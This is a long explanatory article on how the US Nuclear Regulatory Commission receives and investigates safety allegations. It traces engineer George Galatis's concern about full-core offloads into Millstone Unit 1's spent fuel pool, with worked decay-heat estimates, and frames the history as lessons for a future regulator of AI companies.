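# How the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Handles Safety Allegations: The Millstone Shutdown and What It Offers an AI Regulator

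## The NRC, its licensees and the meaning of an allegation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the United States agency that licenses and inspects commercial nuclear power plants and thousands of other users of radioactive material. Anyone, including workers at those plants, can bring it a safety complaint. The agency calls these complaints allegations and has a formal system for receiving, sorting and investigating them. The system's best-known failure came at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut, where an engineer named George Galatis began questioning in 1992 how the company handled fuel during refuelling. By the spring of 1996 all three reactors were out of service. Anyone designing a regulator for AI companies faces a similar problem in receiving complaints, because a company's own staff will often learn of a hazard before outsiders do.

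A plant's licensee is the company that holds its NRC licence. At Millstone, the licensee was Northeast Utilities and its subsidiary, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* places the first responsibility for safety on the licensee. It encourages workers to raise concerns with their employer first, but says they may go directly to the NRC at any time.

### What a licence holds a plant to

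*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) traces the form of the reactor licence to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which required two steps. A utility first submitted a safety analysis of the reactor it wanted to build, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a construction permit if it found the analysis acceptable. Once the plant was complete and the commission was satisfied that it was safe, the utility received a licence to load fuel and begin operation. The commission judged each application individually because reactor technology was too new for universal standards and because it wanted companies to try different designs. In 1956 the chairman of its outside advisory panel told a congressional committee that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

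As a result, a plant must meet both general regulations and obligations specific to that plant. Its licensing basis is the set of requirements and written commitments on which the NRC licensed it and against which the NRC judges its operation. The main document is the Final Safety Analysis Report (FSAR), which describes the plant's design and contains the analyses that show it is safe. For example, an FSAR gives the amount of heat a cooling system can remove and the conditions under which the designers assumed it would have to do so. If the company later runs the plant outside those conditions, the practice may be safe, but nobody has demonstrated that to the NRC. This distinction between unsafe and unanalysed practices recurs throughout the Millstone case.

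The NRC could not approve every change made to a plant over decades of operation, so Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) lets a licensee make some changes, and run some tests and experiments, without prior approval. The licensee reviews the proposed change against criteria in the rule. If the change fails any of them, the company must apply for a licence amendment and get approval before going ahead. One criterion today is whether the change would cause a "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. The version in force during the Millstone dispute was stricter on paper. It required prior approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question", which included any possible increase in the probability or consequences of an accident already analysed. Under either version, the licensee does the review itself,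 and NRC inspectors see it afterwards, if at all. The arrangement works only if somebody inside the company notices that a practice has departed from the final safety analysis report (FSAR) and asks whether it needs approval.

The NRC now wants to widen this freedom. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026), a rule the agency proposed in July would let licensees use probabilistic risk assessment, a numerical estimate of how likely various accidents are, to show that a change stays below the threshold. Licensees could also alter some of the analytical methods in an FSAR without approval if they checked their models under an NRC-approved programme. The agency says the risk figures would supplement the existing licensing basis, not replace it. The proposal was still pending in late October, when the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations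 under the 2025 executive order behind the overhaul. That change, according to gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026), concerned the use of government test data in licence applications.

### Refuelling and the spent fuel pool

The practice that Galatis questioned involved the spent fuel pool, a deep, steel-lined concrete basin that holds fuel after it leaves the reactor. The chain reaction stops within seconds of a shutdown, but the radioactive atoms it produced keep decaying and heating the fuel. They give off roughly one per cent of the reactor's full power after an hour, half a per cent after a day and a fifth of a per cent after ten days. A reactor that produces 2,000 megawatts of heat at full power therefore still produces about 10 megawatts a day after shutdown. Pumps circulate the pool water through heat exchangers to remove this heat, and several metres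 of water above the fuel shield people working nearby from radiation. If the cooling stops, the water warms and can eventually boil. If nobody replaces the water that boils off, the fuel can eventually be exposed.

Operators typically shut a reactor down every 18 to 24 months to refuel it. They open the reactor vessel, flood the space above it and move fuel under water to the spent fuel pool. They replace the spent fuel, about a third of the total, with fresh fuel. The crew can move only that third and rearrange the rest inside the vessel, or it can do a full-core offload, moving all the fuel to the pool and later returning the usable two-thirds. An empty vessel is easier to inspect and repair, but until the fuel returns, the pool has to cool about three times as much freshly discharged fuel.

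Timing also matters because the heat falls fastest in the first hours and days. A safety analysis assumes a delay time, the hours between shutdown and the first movement of fuel to the pool. A crew that starts early puts hotter fuel into the water than the analysis allowed for. Galatis's concern rested on a heat calculation of this kind and on whether Millstone's licensing basis permitted what its crews were doing.

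### Who does what at the NRC

The NRC staff closest to a plant are its resident inspectors, who work at the site and belong to one of four regional offices. Millstone comes under Region I, in a branch that also oversees Beaver Valley and Seabrook, according to the NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* page. At headquarters, the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation handles licensing. Its staff assign a project manager to each plant, process licence amendments and review technical matters that include spent fuel pools, according to the NRC's *Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* page. The inspectors who watch a refuelling therefore work in a different part of the agency from the staff who know what the licence permits.

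Until 2026 two more offices dealt with violations. The Office of Investigations, which dates from 1982, looked into suspected wrongdoing by licensees and their contractors. Its investigators could issue subpoenas and referred possible crimes to the Department of Justice. The Office of Enforcement administered sanctions and oversaw the allegation programme.

The Inspector General handles complaints about the NRC itself. A worker who thinks a licensee is breaking the rules makes an allegation, but one who thinks NRC inspectors knew and did nothing should go to the Inspector General. The NRC OIG's *OIG Hotline* page invites reports, anonymous or not, of employee misconduct and mismanaged agency programmes. NRC staff who receive a complaint about a colleague must pass it to the Inspector General and may not process it as an allegation. Millstone gave rise to complaints about both the licensee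 and the NRC.

These names apply to most of the history, but the structure changed in 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026), a law firm's account, describes the agency's most significant reorganisation since 1987. The Office of Enforcement stopped being a separate office, and the Office of Investigations became a division. Investigators, reactor inspectors, the regional administrators and the managers of the allegation programme now answer to a new Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector. The NRC acknowledged that breaking up the enforcement office would lose some efficiency, and promised strong oversight to keep decisions consistent. The change was complete by 18 September, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC's chairman in a letter whether the agency had weighed the combined effect of its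 many reforms on safety and independent oversight.

### What counts as an allegation

The NRC handles allegations under a directive, *Management of Allegations* (2024), which defines an allegation as a "declaration, statement, or assertion of impropriety or inadequacy associated ..." whose validity nobody has yet established. The person or organisation that makes one is the alleger. An alleger may be a plant worker, a member of the public or a campaign group, may stay anonymous, and does not have to prove anything. The allegation does not have to involve a breach of a rule. The NRC calls an allegation substantiated if it proves true in whole or in part, which is a separate finding from a violation.

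The directive's definition of an allegation excludes petitions under the NRC's other formal procedures and problems that a licensee's employees report to the NRC as part of their ordinary duties. It also excludes anything already in the licensee's corrective action programme, the internal system in which a plant records its problems and tracks their repair, unless someone asserts that the company is failing to follow up. An engineer who files an internal report and mentions it to a resident inspector has therefore not made an allegation, but would make one by adding that management is suppressing the report.

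The NRC uses "wrongdoing" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean a violation committed deliberately or through careless disregard of the requirements. A crew that misreads a procedure and breaks a licence condition has committed a violation, but establishing wrongdoing requires evidence about what people knew and intended. Trained investigators handle such cases instead of engineers.

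The directive defines a chilling effect as a perception among workers that someone is discouraging or suppressing safety concerns, whether or not managers intended it. When that perception spreads through a work group or a shift, the NRC calls it a chilled work environment. The opposite is a safety-conscious work environment, in which people feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC treats a complaint about a chilled workplace as an allegation and can substantiate it, but cannot issue a notice of violation on that ground alone, because no regulation requires a licensee to maintain a safety-conscious work environment. The NRC therefore has a weaker remedy for a chilled workplace than for a faulty weld.

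### The safety question and the retaliation question

Many allegations involve two disputes, one over whether the plant is safe and complies with its licensing basis, and the other over whether the employer punished a worker for raising the first. The answers are independent, so an engineer can be mistaken about a cooling system and still be the victim of unlawful retaliation, or be right about it and lose a job for unrelated reasons. Calculations and design documents settle the safety question, while the retaliation question depends on personnel files and managers' motives.

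The law shields what the NRC calls protected activity, which includes telling the employer or the NRC about a suspected violation, asking the NRC to act against the employer, testifying before Congress, and refusing to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing out the illegality. Discrimination here means adverse action that an employer takes at least partly because of protected activity. Adverse action includes dismissal, but a missed annual pay rise, a lower appraisal or a transfer to a less desirable post can also qualify. Before the NRC will investigate, the alleger must supply facts that support a reasonable inference that protected activity took place, that the employer took adverse action, that the people responsible knew of the activity, and that the activity was at least part of their reason.

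If the NRC then finds discrimination, it can penalise the licensee, but it cannot give the worker a job back or award lost pay. To seek either remedy, the worker must file a separate complaint with the Department of Labor within 180 days of the discriminatory act or of learning about it. Mediation through the NRC's own programme does not extend this deadline. The two agencies can therefore examine the same dismissal for different purposes.

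Confidentiality also works differently for the two disputes. A worker can usually question the safety of the fuel pool in confidence, because NRC staff share an alleger's name only with colleagues who need it, except in cases such as a court order or an urgent threat to safety. Investigators can't look into a complaint that the worker was punished for raising the concern without asking managers about that person, so the NRC normally declines to investigate discrimination if the alleger insists on anonymity.

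### The public route

Galatis eventually used a public procedure as well. Section 2.206 of the NRC's rules, which dates from the agency's founding in 1975, lets anyone ask the NRC to take enforcement action against a licensee, such as suspending or revoking a licence. Under the NRC's *Review Process for 10 CFR 2.206 Petitions* (2019), a petition must be in writing, state the action the petitioner wants and give supporting facts. General opposition to nuclear power is not enough. The NRC publishes the petition with the petitioner's name and sends the licensee a copy. People who want their identity protected have to use another process, usually the allegation programme. NRC staff also refer any part of a petition that accuses a licensee of wrongdoing to that programme.

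In return for the exposure, a petitioner whose request passes the initial review gets a formal written decision from the director of the responsible office, who may grant the request in full, grant part of it or refuse it. The commissioners may review that decision on their own initiative within 25 days, but they do not accept requests for review. The order in which a person uses the two routes can also matter, because the 2019 directive tells NRC staff not to accept a petition on an issue they have already dealt with as an allegation. Instead, staff publish their earlier conclusion without revealing that an allegation prompted it.

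## The allegation system before Millstone became a national case, 1974 to 1994

Congress divided retaliation cases between the NRC and the Department of Labor to fill a gap in the law. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which created the NRC, did not explicitly protect workers who raised concerns. According to *Reassessment of the NRC's Program for Protecting Allegers Against Retaliation* (Lieberman, Greeves and colleagues, 1994), the NRC decided in 1977 that its general powers already let it investigate retaliation and punish companies for it, but its staff did not think it could use those powers to get a worker's job back. In 1978 Congress gave that task to the Department of Labor by adding section 210, later renumbered 211, to the act.

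Much of the rest of the system dates from 1982. That year the NRC issued rules forbidding licensees and their contractors to retaliate, set up the Office of Investigations and adopted its first agency-wide procedures for allegations. It also signed an agreement with the Department of Labor. Under the working arrangements that followed in 1983, the NRC would not normally investigate a retaliation case while the department was investigating it. This avoided duplication, and the department knew more about employment disputes. The law also required the department to finish an investigation within 30 days.

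In practice the department took about 80 days on average. Its Wage and Hour Division received more than 60,000 complaints a year, but only about 100 concerned retaliation against whistleblowers, so few of its investigators had much experience with such cases. If either side contested the finding, the worker had to argue the case before an administrative law judge, usually with a privately hired lawyer. The Secretary of Labor then took about 15 more months on average to issue a final decision. Until the spring of 1992 the NRC normally waited for that decision before penalising a company, and in some cases the five-year time limit on fines ran out first.

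From 1988, the NRC sent companies an interim "chilling effect letter" when Labor Department investigators found discrimination. The NRC asked what the company was doing to reassure other workers, even if the company did not accept the finding.

### How a complaint moved in 1990

The NRC issued its policy on allegations to all staff in June 1987 as manual chapter 0517, and reissued it in April 1990. Each office wrote its own instructions for applying the chapter. *Office Letter No. 1003, Revision 1* (Murley, 1990) sets out the instructions for the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which Murley directed.

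Any NRC employee could receive an allegation. That person had five working days to write it up and pass it to the office's allegations coordinator, along with any original letter and its envelope. The coordinator then decided which office should handle it. Complaints about a single site generally went to the regional office, and headquarters handled problems that might affect many plants.

An Allegation Review Board had to meet within ten working days after the coordinator notified its chair. The director of the reactor inspection division chaired the three-member headquarters board. The other members were the coordinator and a director from the projects side, usually the one responsible for the plant. The head of the Office of Investigations had a standing invitation. The manager whose branch would do the work proposed a plan. The board judged how serious the safety problem might be, approved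 or changed the plan, and set a priority. It also decided whether to refer the matter to the licensee and whether to ask the Office of Investigations to look into possible wrongdoing.

The branch wrote to the alleger within ten working days of the meeting, restating the concern and inviting corrections. The board had approved a schedule for resolving the concern, but there was no fixed deadline. If an allegation was still open after 180 days, the board reviewed the reasons for the delay, then did so again every three months. Cases with the Office of Investigations or the Department of Labor were normally exempt from these reviews, although they were often the slowest. When the work was done, the branch sent the alleger its findings. The board saw the case again mainly if the outcome differed substantially from the plan.

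Lieberman and colleagues found that the boards had little written guidance on how to reach these decisions. The Office of Investigations rarely opened a full investigation into a retaliation case unless it was rated "high" priority, so staff sometimes assigned that rating just to get a case investigated. The tracking database recorded the progress of each allegation, but nobody used it to look for trends at a plant.

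### What the NRC knew about Millstone

Millstone produced a large and varied caseload. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Partial response to FOIA request for documents on allegations* (2020) lists letters, mostly from 1988 to 1990, about Millstone and Connecticut Yankee, another Northeast plant. Allegers had complained about valve testing, security staffing, pigeons, a trailer with radioactive markings parked in downtown New London, and work on an air-lock hatch that could have stopped people from leaving the containment building. The NRC answered these complaints one at a time, often within a few months, though at least one 1988 file stayed open until December 1989.

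A later case shows what this method could do and what it left alone. In April 1992 a caller told the NRC about defective studs for a reactor head and defective bolts left over from the construction of Unit 3. Northeast's internal concerns programme had already commissioned a review of the bolts. NRC inspectors found that review cursory and its conclusions unsupported by its own text, so they pressed the company to test more samples, and the bolts passed. In March 1993 the NRC told the caller that it considered the matter closed, though it was still reviewing how Northeast bought parts (Fuhrmeister, 1993, *Reactor Head Studs and Bolts from Millstone Unit 3 Construction*). The NRC had answered the question about the bolts correctly. It had also learned that Northeast's programme for worried employees could produce a poor investigation, which mattered for other safety concerns too.

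The complaints about retaliation formed a clearer pattern. The NRC wrote to Northeast three times in the summer of 1988 about Department of Labor findings of discrimination, and each time the company replied with the steps it was taking. In the autumn of 1989 the department's investigators made further findings against the company, including one about how it credited an employee's leave. The NRC sent another chilling effect letter in March 1990. A speaker read from that letter at a public meeting in New London, near the plant, on 7 October 1993, and the text is preserved in a transcript, the NRC's *Review Team for Reassessment of the NRC's Handling of Retaliation Allegations* (1993).

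The transcript does not name the speaker, but the details fit Donald Del Core, an instrument technician whom Northeast fired in 1991. According to Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness*, Del Core said he and a colleague had filed about 1,000 complaints with the NRC, some of them about faulty radiation monitors. He later received a settlement but never worked in the industry again. The speaker in New London said he and a colleague had raised about 100 concerns in their first special inspection, and that the NRC had substantiated 75 to 80 per cent of them. He conceded that some of the concerns were minor or unrelated to safety.

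His account of his retaliation claims shows how a complaint could go unexamined by both agencies. He had reported four incidents, three of them from the spring of 1988. A Department of Labor judge dismissed the claims about those three because they missed the 30-day filing deadline, without deciding whether the incidents had happened. He said the NRC never examined them either, and by 1993 its own five-year limit had passed. Congress extended the Department of Labor's filing deadline to 180 days in 1992, which was too late to help him.

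Paul Blanch, who had worked for Northeast for 20 years, had reported a defect in Rosemount pressure transmitters, which were used at many reactors. Lieberman and colleagues list the transmitters among the industry-wide safety issues that the NRC learned about from employees. Blanch told the New London meeting that it had taken him four years to get the NRC to deal with the problem. He left the company in February 1993, before the NRC fined Northeast $100,000 for its treatment of him, the maximum for a single act of discrimination. He complained that senior managers had suffered nothing worse than bad publicity, and said he now advised workers who called him to keep quiet and collect their pay.

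### Why the NRC thought this was enough

The NRC asked whether these cases had frightened the rest of the workforce. Stephen Scace, the Northeast vice president in charge of Millstone, described its inquiries the next morning, according to the NRC's transcript of that session. He said that NRC staff interviewed more than 100 employees in 1990, and the overwhelming majority said they were comfortable taking safety issues to their managers. In December 1991 the staff reviewed a large body of documents and found some weaknesses in management. Both times, according to Scace, the staff concluded that there was no chilling effect.

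But one of the company's own task groups had reported distrust between staff and managers in August 1991. In his presentation two years later, Scace mentioned a 1991 task group on the handling of allegations, but only its advice to make the internal concerns programme more visible. He also cited the fall in allegations to the NRC since the end of 1991 as a sign of a healthy workplace, and said the company's goal was zero.

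Neither the interviews nor the falling numbers were enough to support that conclusion. Lieberman and colleagues pointed out that an employee who is afraid to raise concerns may also be afraid to say so to a stranger from the NRC. Someone might also answer "yes" when asked about reporting safety concerns, but mean only that they would report an imminent failure of emergency cooling, not a smaller problem. A fall in allegations could mean that managers were solving problems or that workers had stopped reporting them.

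The NRC held the licensee responsible for safety and expected it to correct itself if the agency dealt with each fault as it surfaced. The agency oversaw more than 100 reactors and over 6,000 other licensees, and could check only a small part of what they did. Its staff therefore looked first for an immediate hazard, often asked the company to investigate other concerns, and reserved penalties for proven violations. Scace defended these priorities. One investigation into retaliation at Northeast had lasted more than two years, but he saw no safety problem in the delay because the NRC had already settled the technical questions and the employee still had a job.

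Fines were supposed to deter repeat violations, but Lieberman and colleagues acknowledged that for a power company the main effect of a fine was the publicity. A speaker, probably Del Core, argued that suspending Millstone's licence for 30 days, at a cost he put at $30 million, would have got the company's attention. He also objected to the NRC's use of discretion not to cite some violations, which he said left companies with clean records that kept later fines low. Inspection letters that Fuhrmeister sent to the caller who had raised concerns about the bolts show that in 1992 the NRC excused several problems at Millstone because the company had found and corrected them. This practice gave the company a reason to look for faults. In January 1993, however, the agency also told Northeast that its managers had not given proper attention to fixes promised after earlier violations.

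### The 1993–94 review

The New London sessions were part of a national review. In the summer of 1993 the NRC's Inspector General reported that the agency's handling of retaliation complaints did not adequately protect allegers, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the subject. On 6 July the NRC's executive director appointed a team of five senior officials under James Lieberman, the director of enforcement. The team was asked to determine whether the agency had done enough, within its existing powers, to let workers raise concerns without fear. It also had to consider whether the agency should step in before threatened retaliation occurred, and whether it should investigate without waiting for the Department of Labor.

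The team wrote to about 300 people who had filed complaints or represented someone who had, and held public meetings near plants in Texas, Arizona, Connecticut and Tennessee. Several speakers in New London objected that the team included the heads of the enforcement and investigations offices, whose work was under review. A coalition of whistleblowers asked for two seats on the team but did not get them. Northeast urged the team not to overhaul the process, which it considered thorough.

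The team's report of January 1994 was harsher than its membership might have suggested. It concluded that the NRC "has not taken sufficient steps within its authority" to create the right conditions. Between 1990 and 1992 the agency received 433 allegations of discrimination at power reactors. By December 1993 it had taken a total of 40 enforcement actions for discrimination, 23 of them with fines. The report also acknowledged that the "protection" offered to workers was limited, because the law made retaliation illegal but no agency undertook to defend a worker who suffered it. The team worried that explaining this to workers might discourage them from using the system.

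Its 47 recommendations included:

- a full-time senior manager for allegations, with regular audits of the review boards' decisions (the existing headquarters post had been vacant for an extended period, and regional coordinators had not met for more than 18 months);
- a database that could reveal trends or sudden increases at a plant, and published counts of allegations for each site;
- a survey to measure whether workers felt free to speak, in place of unreliable interviews;
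- a larger maximum fine, of $500,000 a day for each violation, and about 18 more full investigations of discrimination a year;
- a voluntary "holding period" in which companies would maintain the pay and benefits of a worker who alleged retaliation until they or the Department of Labor had looked into it.

The team also wanted the department's investigators to be able to order reinstatement at once. It wanted the department to defend the investigators' findings in court-like hearings so that workers did not have to do it alone. Both changes needed legislation.

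Almost all the allegers who commented opposed referring concerns back to the licensee, which some called "the wolf guarding the sheep". The team agreed that the practice damaged the NRC's credibility and considered ending it. But it decided that the agency had too few inspectors to check every concern itself, and recommended clearer criteria for referrals instead.

In March 1994, *Response to the Report of the Review Team* (Taylor, 1994) gave the commissioners the executive director's plan for acting on the recommendations. The NRC created the senior post of Agency Allegation Advisor, whose holder began publishing reports on the programme, including *Annual Report Status of Allegation Program* (Baker and Gillespie). The Inspector General issued an audit of the agency's progress on 5 March 1996, according to an NRC list of that year's reports. A later NRC account says staff had completed 45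 of the 47 recommendations by the 1999 fiscal year. Galatis decided to go to the NRC in 1994, when that work had barely started.

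## The engineer's concern about the fuel pool, 1992 to August 1995

In March 1992 Galatis, who worked in Northeast's nuclear group, had to order a part for a heat exchanger in the spent fuel cooling system at Millstone Unit 1, the oldest of the three reactors. To choose the right part he needed to know how much heat the system carried away, but when he checked the plant's safety report, he found no heat calculation for the way the plant actually refuelled. TIME's *Nuclear Warriors*, a March 1996 cover story that draws heavily on his account, gives his estimate that crews were putting 23 million British thermal units (BTU) of heat per hour into a pool that the company had analysed for 8 million. A BTU is the heat needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit.

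Galatis took the problem to George Betancourt, a senior colleague who had specialised in spent fuel for years. Betancourt told him that Unit 1 had been moving full cores to the pool since the early 1970s, although the safety report treated this as an emergency procedure. According to TIME, crews also sometimes began 65 hours after shutdown, although the analysis assumed a delay of 250 hours. The magazine put the saving at about two weeks per refuelling, during which Northeast would have paid $500,000 a day for replacement power. Starting at 65 hours instead of 250 accounts for just under eight of those days.

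NRC investigators later confirmed the pattern. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) lists ten full-core offloads between 1974 and 1991 that began before 250 hours, including seven that began before 150 hours.

### What the safety analysis covered

The FSAR described two refuelling cases. In the normal case, crews moved a third of the core after 150 hours, and the pool's own heat exchangers could remove all the heat. In the abnormal or emergency case, they moved the full core after 250 hours, and cooling the pool also required the shutdown cooling system, which mainly removes decay heat from the reactor. Northeast used the same two cases in June 1988, when it asked the NRC for permission to store more fuel in the pool. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (1989) accepted the analysis.

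For the normal case, Northeast had to show that the water would stay below 150°F (66°C) even if one piece of equipment failed. For the abnormal case, it could assume that everything worked, and the limit was 212°F, the boiling point. Northeast calculated a temperature of 137°F for the normal case, or 140°F if a pool pump failed, and 121°F with a full core in the pool and both cooling systems running. It did not calculate what would happen if the shutdown cooling system failed while a full core was in the pool.

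This omission was central to Galatis's concern. Northeast had moved the full core in at least ten of Unit 1's first thirteen refuellings, so its crews' usual practice had only been held to the lenient standard. The crews also had to connect the two cooling systems by opening valves between them, and the NRC found that they had no written procedure for this from 1980 to 1991.

The company eventually conceded the point in an event report of October 1993. *Fukushima Lessons Learned Tier 3 Items* (2012), a letter from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reproduces the report. Northeast wrote that Unit 1 "typically performs a full core offload". Under the single-failure test, the pool water would exceed 150°F during such an offload if nobody intervened.

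### Checking the heat load

A standard approximation for decay heat is enough to test whether Galatis's numbers were reasonable:

P/P0 = 0.0622 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

Here P is the decay heat, P0 is the reactor's full thermal power, and t and T are times in seconds: t is the time since shutdown, and T is the time the fuel spent in the operating reactor. Unit 1 had a thermal power of 2,011 megawatts. Northeast's 1988 analysis assumed that the fuel had spent 1,825 days in the reactor, which makes T about 158 million seconds.

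For a full core 250 hours after shutdown, t is 900,000 seconds. The two terms in the brackets are then 0.0644 and 0.0229, which differ by 0.0415. Multiplying by 0.0622 gives 0.0026, or about a quarter of one per cent of full power. That is 5.2 megawatts. One megawatt equals 3.41 million BTU an hour, so the heat output is about 18 million BTU an hour. The table repeats the calculation for other cases. These calculations are illustrations, not reconstructions of Galatis's or Northeast's own figures.

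| Fuel moved to the pool | Hours after shutdown | Heat (megawatts) | Heat (million BTU an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the core | 150 (FSAR normal case) | 2.0 | 7 |
| One third of the core | 65 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Full core | 250 (FSAR abnormal case) | 5.2 | 18 |
| Full core | 150 | 6.1 | 21 |
| Full core | 100 | 6.8 | 23 |
| Full core | 65 | 7.7 | 26 |

The results are close to both of Galatis's figures. A third of a core gives off about 7 million BTU an hour after 150 hours, and the older fuel already in the pool would bring the total nearer to 8 million. A full core gives off 23 million after about 100 hours. The amount of fuel affects the heat more than the timing does. Moving a full core instead of a third triples the heat, while starting at 65 hours instead of 250 raises it by about half.

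The example's simplifications mostly overstate the heat. It treats all the fuel as having spent five years in the reactor, although some was newer. It also puts all the fuel in the pool at once. Northeast assumed that crews moved ten assemblies an hour, so a core of 580 would take 58 hours. If they started 65 hours after shutdown, the heat from that core would have fallen to about 22 million BTU an hour by the time they finished.

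The NRC later found that, during most of these refuellings, the heat load exceeded what the pool's own heat exchangers were designed to remove. Galatis was therefore right that the pool depended on the shutdown cooling system, whose failure nobody had analysed. With that system also running, however, the load never exceeded the total cooling available and the water never passed its temperature limit, which supported Northeast's position that the arrangement had worked so far.

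The heat was also acceptable under some conditions. In November 1995 the NRC (1995) authorised Northeast to move Unit 1's full core after 100 hours, earlier than either case in the FSAR had allowed. By then Northeast had modified the plant so that either of two shutdown cooling trains could serve the pool, and both had to be in working order. In its final ruling in 1999, the agency faulted the early starts but not the routine use of full-core offloads.

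### What could happen, and how likely it was

Galatis told Betancourt that if the main cooling system failed with a full core in the pool, the backup systems might not cope and the water could boil. TIME wrote that this could fill the plant with radioactive steam. It also described a worse accident, in which the pool drained, the fuel overheated outside the reactor's containment, and the release made hundreds of square miles uninhabitable. The heat calculation applies mainly to boiling, because a leak or failed seal can drain a pool whatever its heat load, although fresher fuel would heat up faster once uncovered.

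In 1984 a seal failed at Haddam Neck, another Northeast plant, and 200,000 gallons drained in 20 minutes from a water channel next to the fuel pool. A closed gate separated the channel from the pool. Even so, according to TIME, the NRC insisted that the chance of a drainage accident was infinitesimal. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who had raised similar concerns at another plant, objected that the agency's analysis assumed no more than a third of a core in the pool, when plants across the country routinely moved the full core there.

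Northeast thought that even boiling was unlikely. Its event report assumed that the shutdown cooling system failed just as the last fuel arrived, that the cooling water was at its warmest, and that nobody intervened. Eric DeBarba, its vice president for nuclear engineering, told TIME that staff would have had plenty of time to correct a problem.

A later NRC study of pools across the industry gave some support to this view. It found that losses of cooling had been infrequent, with minor consequences, and that pools were not a dominant part of a plant's overall risk. But it found wide differences between plants and great uncertainty about human error, so the average was a poor guide to the risk at a particular pool. Unit 1 had been in operation since 1970, and according to the NRC, the agency issued no specific guidance on the design of pool cooling until 1975.

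### The same problem at Susquehanna

In 1992, Lochbaum and Don Prevatte found a related problem while working as consultants at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, whose owner wanted to raise the power of its two reactors. Lochbaum was reviewing the fuel pool's cooling system, and Prevatte was reviewing the ventilation of the building around it. Lochbaum (2011), in *Susquehanna Spent Fuel Pool Concerns, and How I Ended Up at UCS*, recalls that they found it by reading each other's work.

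The designers had sized the ventilation to remove 5.2 million BTU an hour from motors, hot pipes and lights, so that emergency equipment in the building would not overheat. They had left out the pool's heat because the pool's own cooling system normally removed it. But the plant's safety analyses assumed that this cooling would stop during a reactor accident. The fuel could then release up to 12.6 million BTU an hour into the building, more than twice what the ventilation could handle. Steam from the boiling pool would condense and flood the basement, disabling equipment that the reactor needed. Radiation might also keep workers from reaching the valves that supplied the pool with fresh water.

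The owner first replied that the pool's normal cooling would keep running, but Lochbaum and Prevatte found that emergency procedures required operators to cut power to all non-emergency systems in the building within an hour. Like Galatis, they had found two analyses that each made sense alone but together left a hazard.

They filed a formal report with the NRC on 27 November 1992. According to Lochbaum, a copy shop had left out every other page of many of the attachments, and the agency dismissed the concerns without noticing that about half the report was missing. The two men then wrote to governors, senators and congressional committees, and the NRC granted them a public meeting on 1 October 1993.

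Six days later the NRC (1993) sent an information notice to every plant with a boiling water reactor, the type used at Susquehanna and at Millstone Unit 1. The notice listed the two engineers' concerns and required "no specific action or written response". In August 1994 the NRC (1994) told a congressman that the issue did not warrant "precipitous action" and that its staff would include it in a wider review of fuel pools.

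The agency finished its assessment of Susquehanna in June 1995 and sent a summary to all nuclear plants on 24 August. The NRC (1995) concluded that the concerns had low safety significance at Susquehanna. It estimated that the pool would come close to boiling about twice in 100,000 years of operation, and that workers would have more than 25 hours to restore cooling.

The estimate had been seven in 100,000 years before the owner made improvements while the NRC was studying the report. The owner installed better instruments, rewrote its emergency procedures and agreed to keep the two units' pools connected so that either unit's cooling could serve both. The agency rated the two engineers' warning as minor, but the warning led to changes that cut the estimated risk by about 70 per cent.

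The NRC also found that refuelling periods accounted for most of the remaining risk, partly because Susquehanna moved full cores, which left less time before the water would boil. It cautioned that other plants' licensing bases might differ widely, so it remained unclear whether Millstone's pool was as safe as Susquehanna's.

### Galatis's concern inside Northeast

Galatis first raised the matter with Northeast's nuclear licensing department, which was responsible for showing that the plant complied with its licence. Staff there told him they had an analysis covering the practice, but could not produce it. An NRC review of a retaliation case gives a similar account. The names are blacked out in the version the NRC (1999) released, but the details fit Galatis. According to the review, a licensing supervisor promised him an NRC memorandum that supposedly approved the company's method, but never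 supplied it.

In June 1992 Galatis wrote a memo calling the pool a licence violation and an unreviewed safety question, which needed NRC approval. He added that some of the pool's cooling pipes could not withstand an earthquake, though the rules required them to. TIME reports that the company did not act on the memo for three months, until he filed an internal notice of violation and Betancourt wrote a memo in support.

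Both men knew that going to the NRC was risky. Betancourt had warned Galatis at the start that it would make him "dogmeat", and Galatis had watched what happened to Paul Blanch. According to TIME, the company's bonus system also rewarded employees who did not raise costly safety issues. Northeast said it had separate bonuses for those who did, but Galatis never received one. In 1991 the company's director of engineering, Mario Bonaca, had warned its senior leadership of a "cultural problem", including managers who tolerated wilful breaches of NRC requirements.

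In January 1993 Galatis met Richard Kacich, the director of nuclear licensing, and asked for an outside opinion from the consulting firm Holtec International. Holtec had designed the pool's new storage racks and done the heat calculations for Northeast's 1988 application, but it agreed with Galatis that Northeast had not analysed the practice. Holtec later warned that a loss of the main cooling system could heat the water to 216°F, enough to boil it.

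Galatis wrote to DeBarba in May 1993 and threatened to go to the NRC. DeBarba set up a task force. According to the NRC's review, Galatis attended four to six meetings, then stopped because he "got fed up" with what he saw as the company's desire to get around the issue. He wrote to DeBarba that he was not satisfied and might "take definitive action, possibly with the NRC". The review also says DeBarba did not respond to a suggestion that an independent team look into the matter. Galatis then took his concerns to Northeast's internal Nuclear Safety Concerns Program and to the NRC.

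### Management's case

DeBarba told TIME that the company had debated the question honestly and that engineers had "legitimate professional differences of opinion". He thought Galatis and Holtec had used overly conservative calculations, and he believed from experience that there was no problem. He also cited a 1977 NRC statement that plants could move a full core when it was "necessary or desirable for operational considerations". He conceded that Galatis had raised a real issue and that the company had rules to follow.

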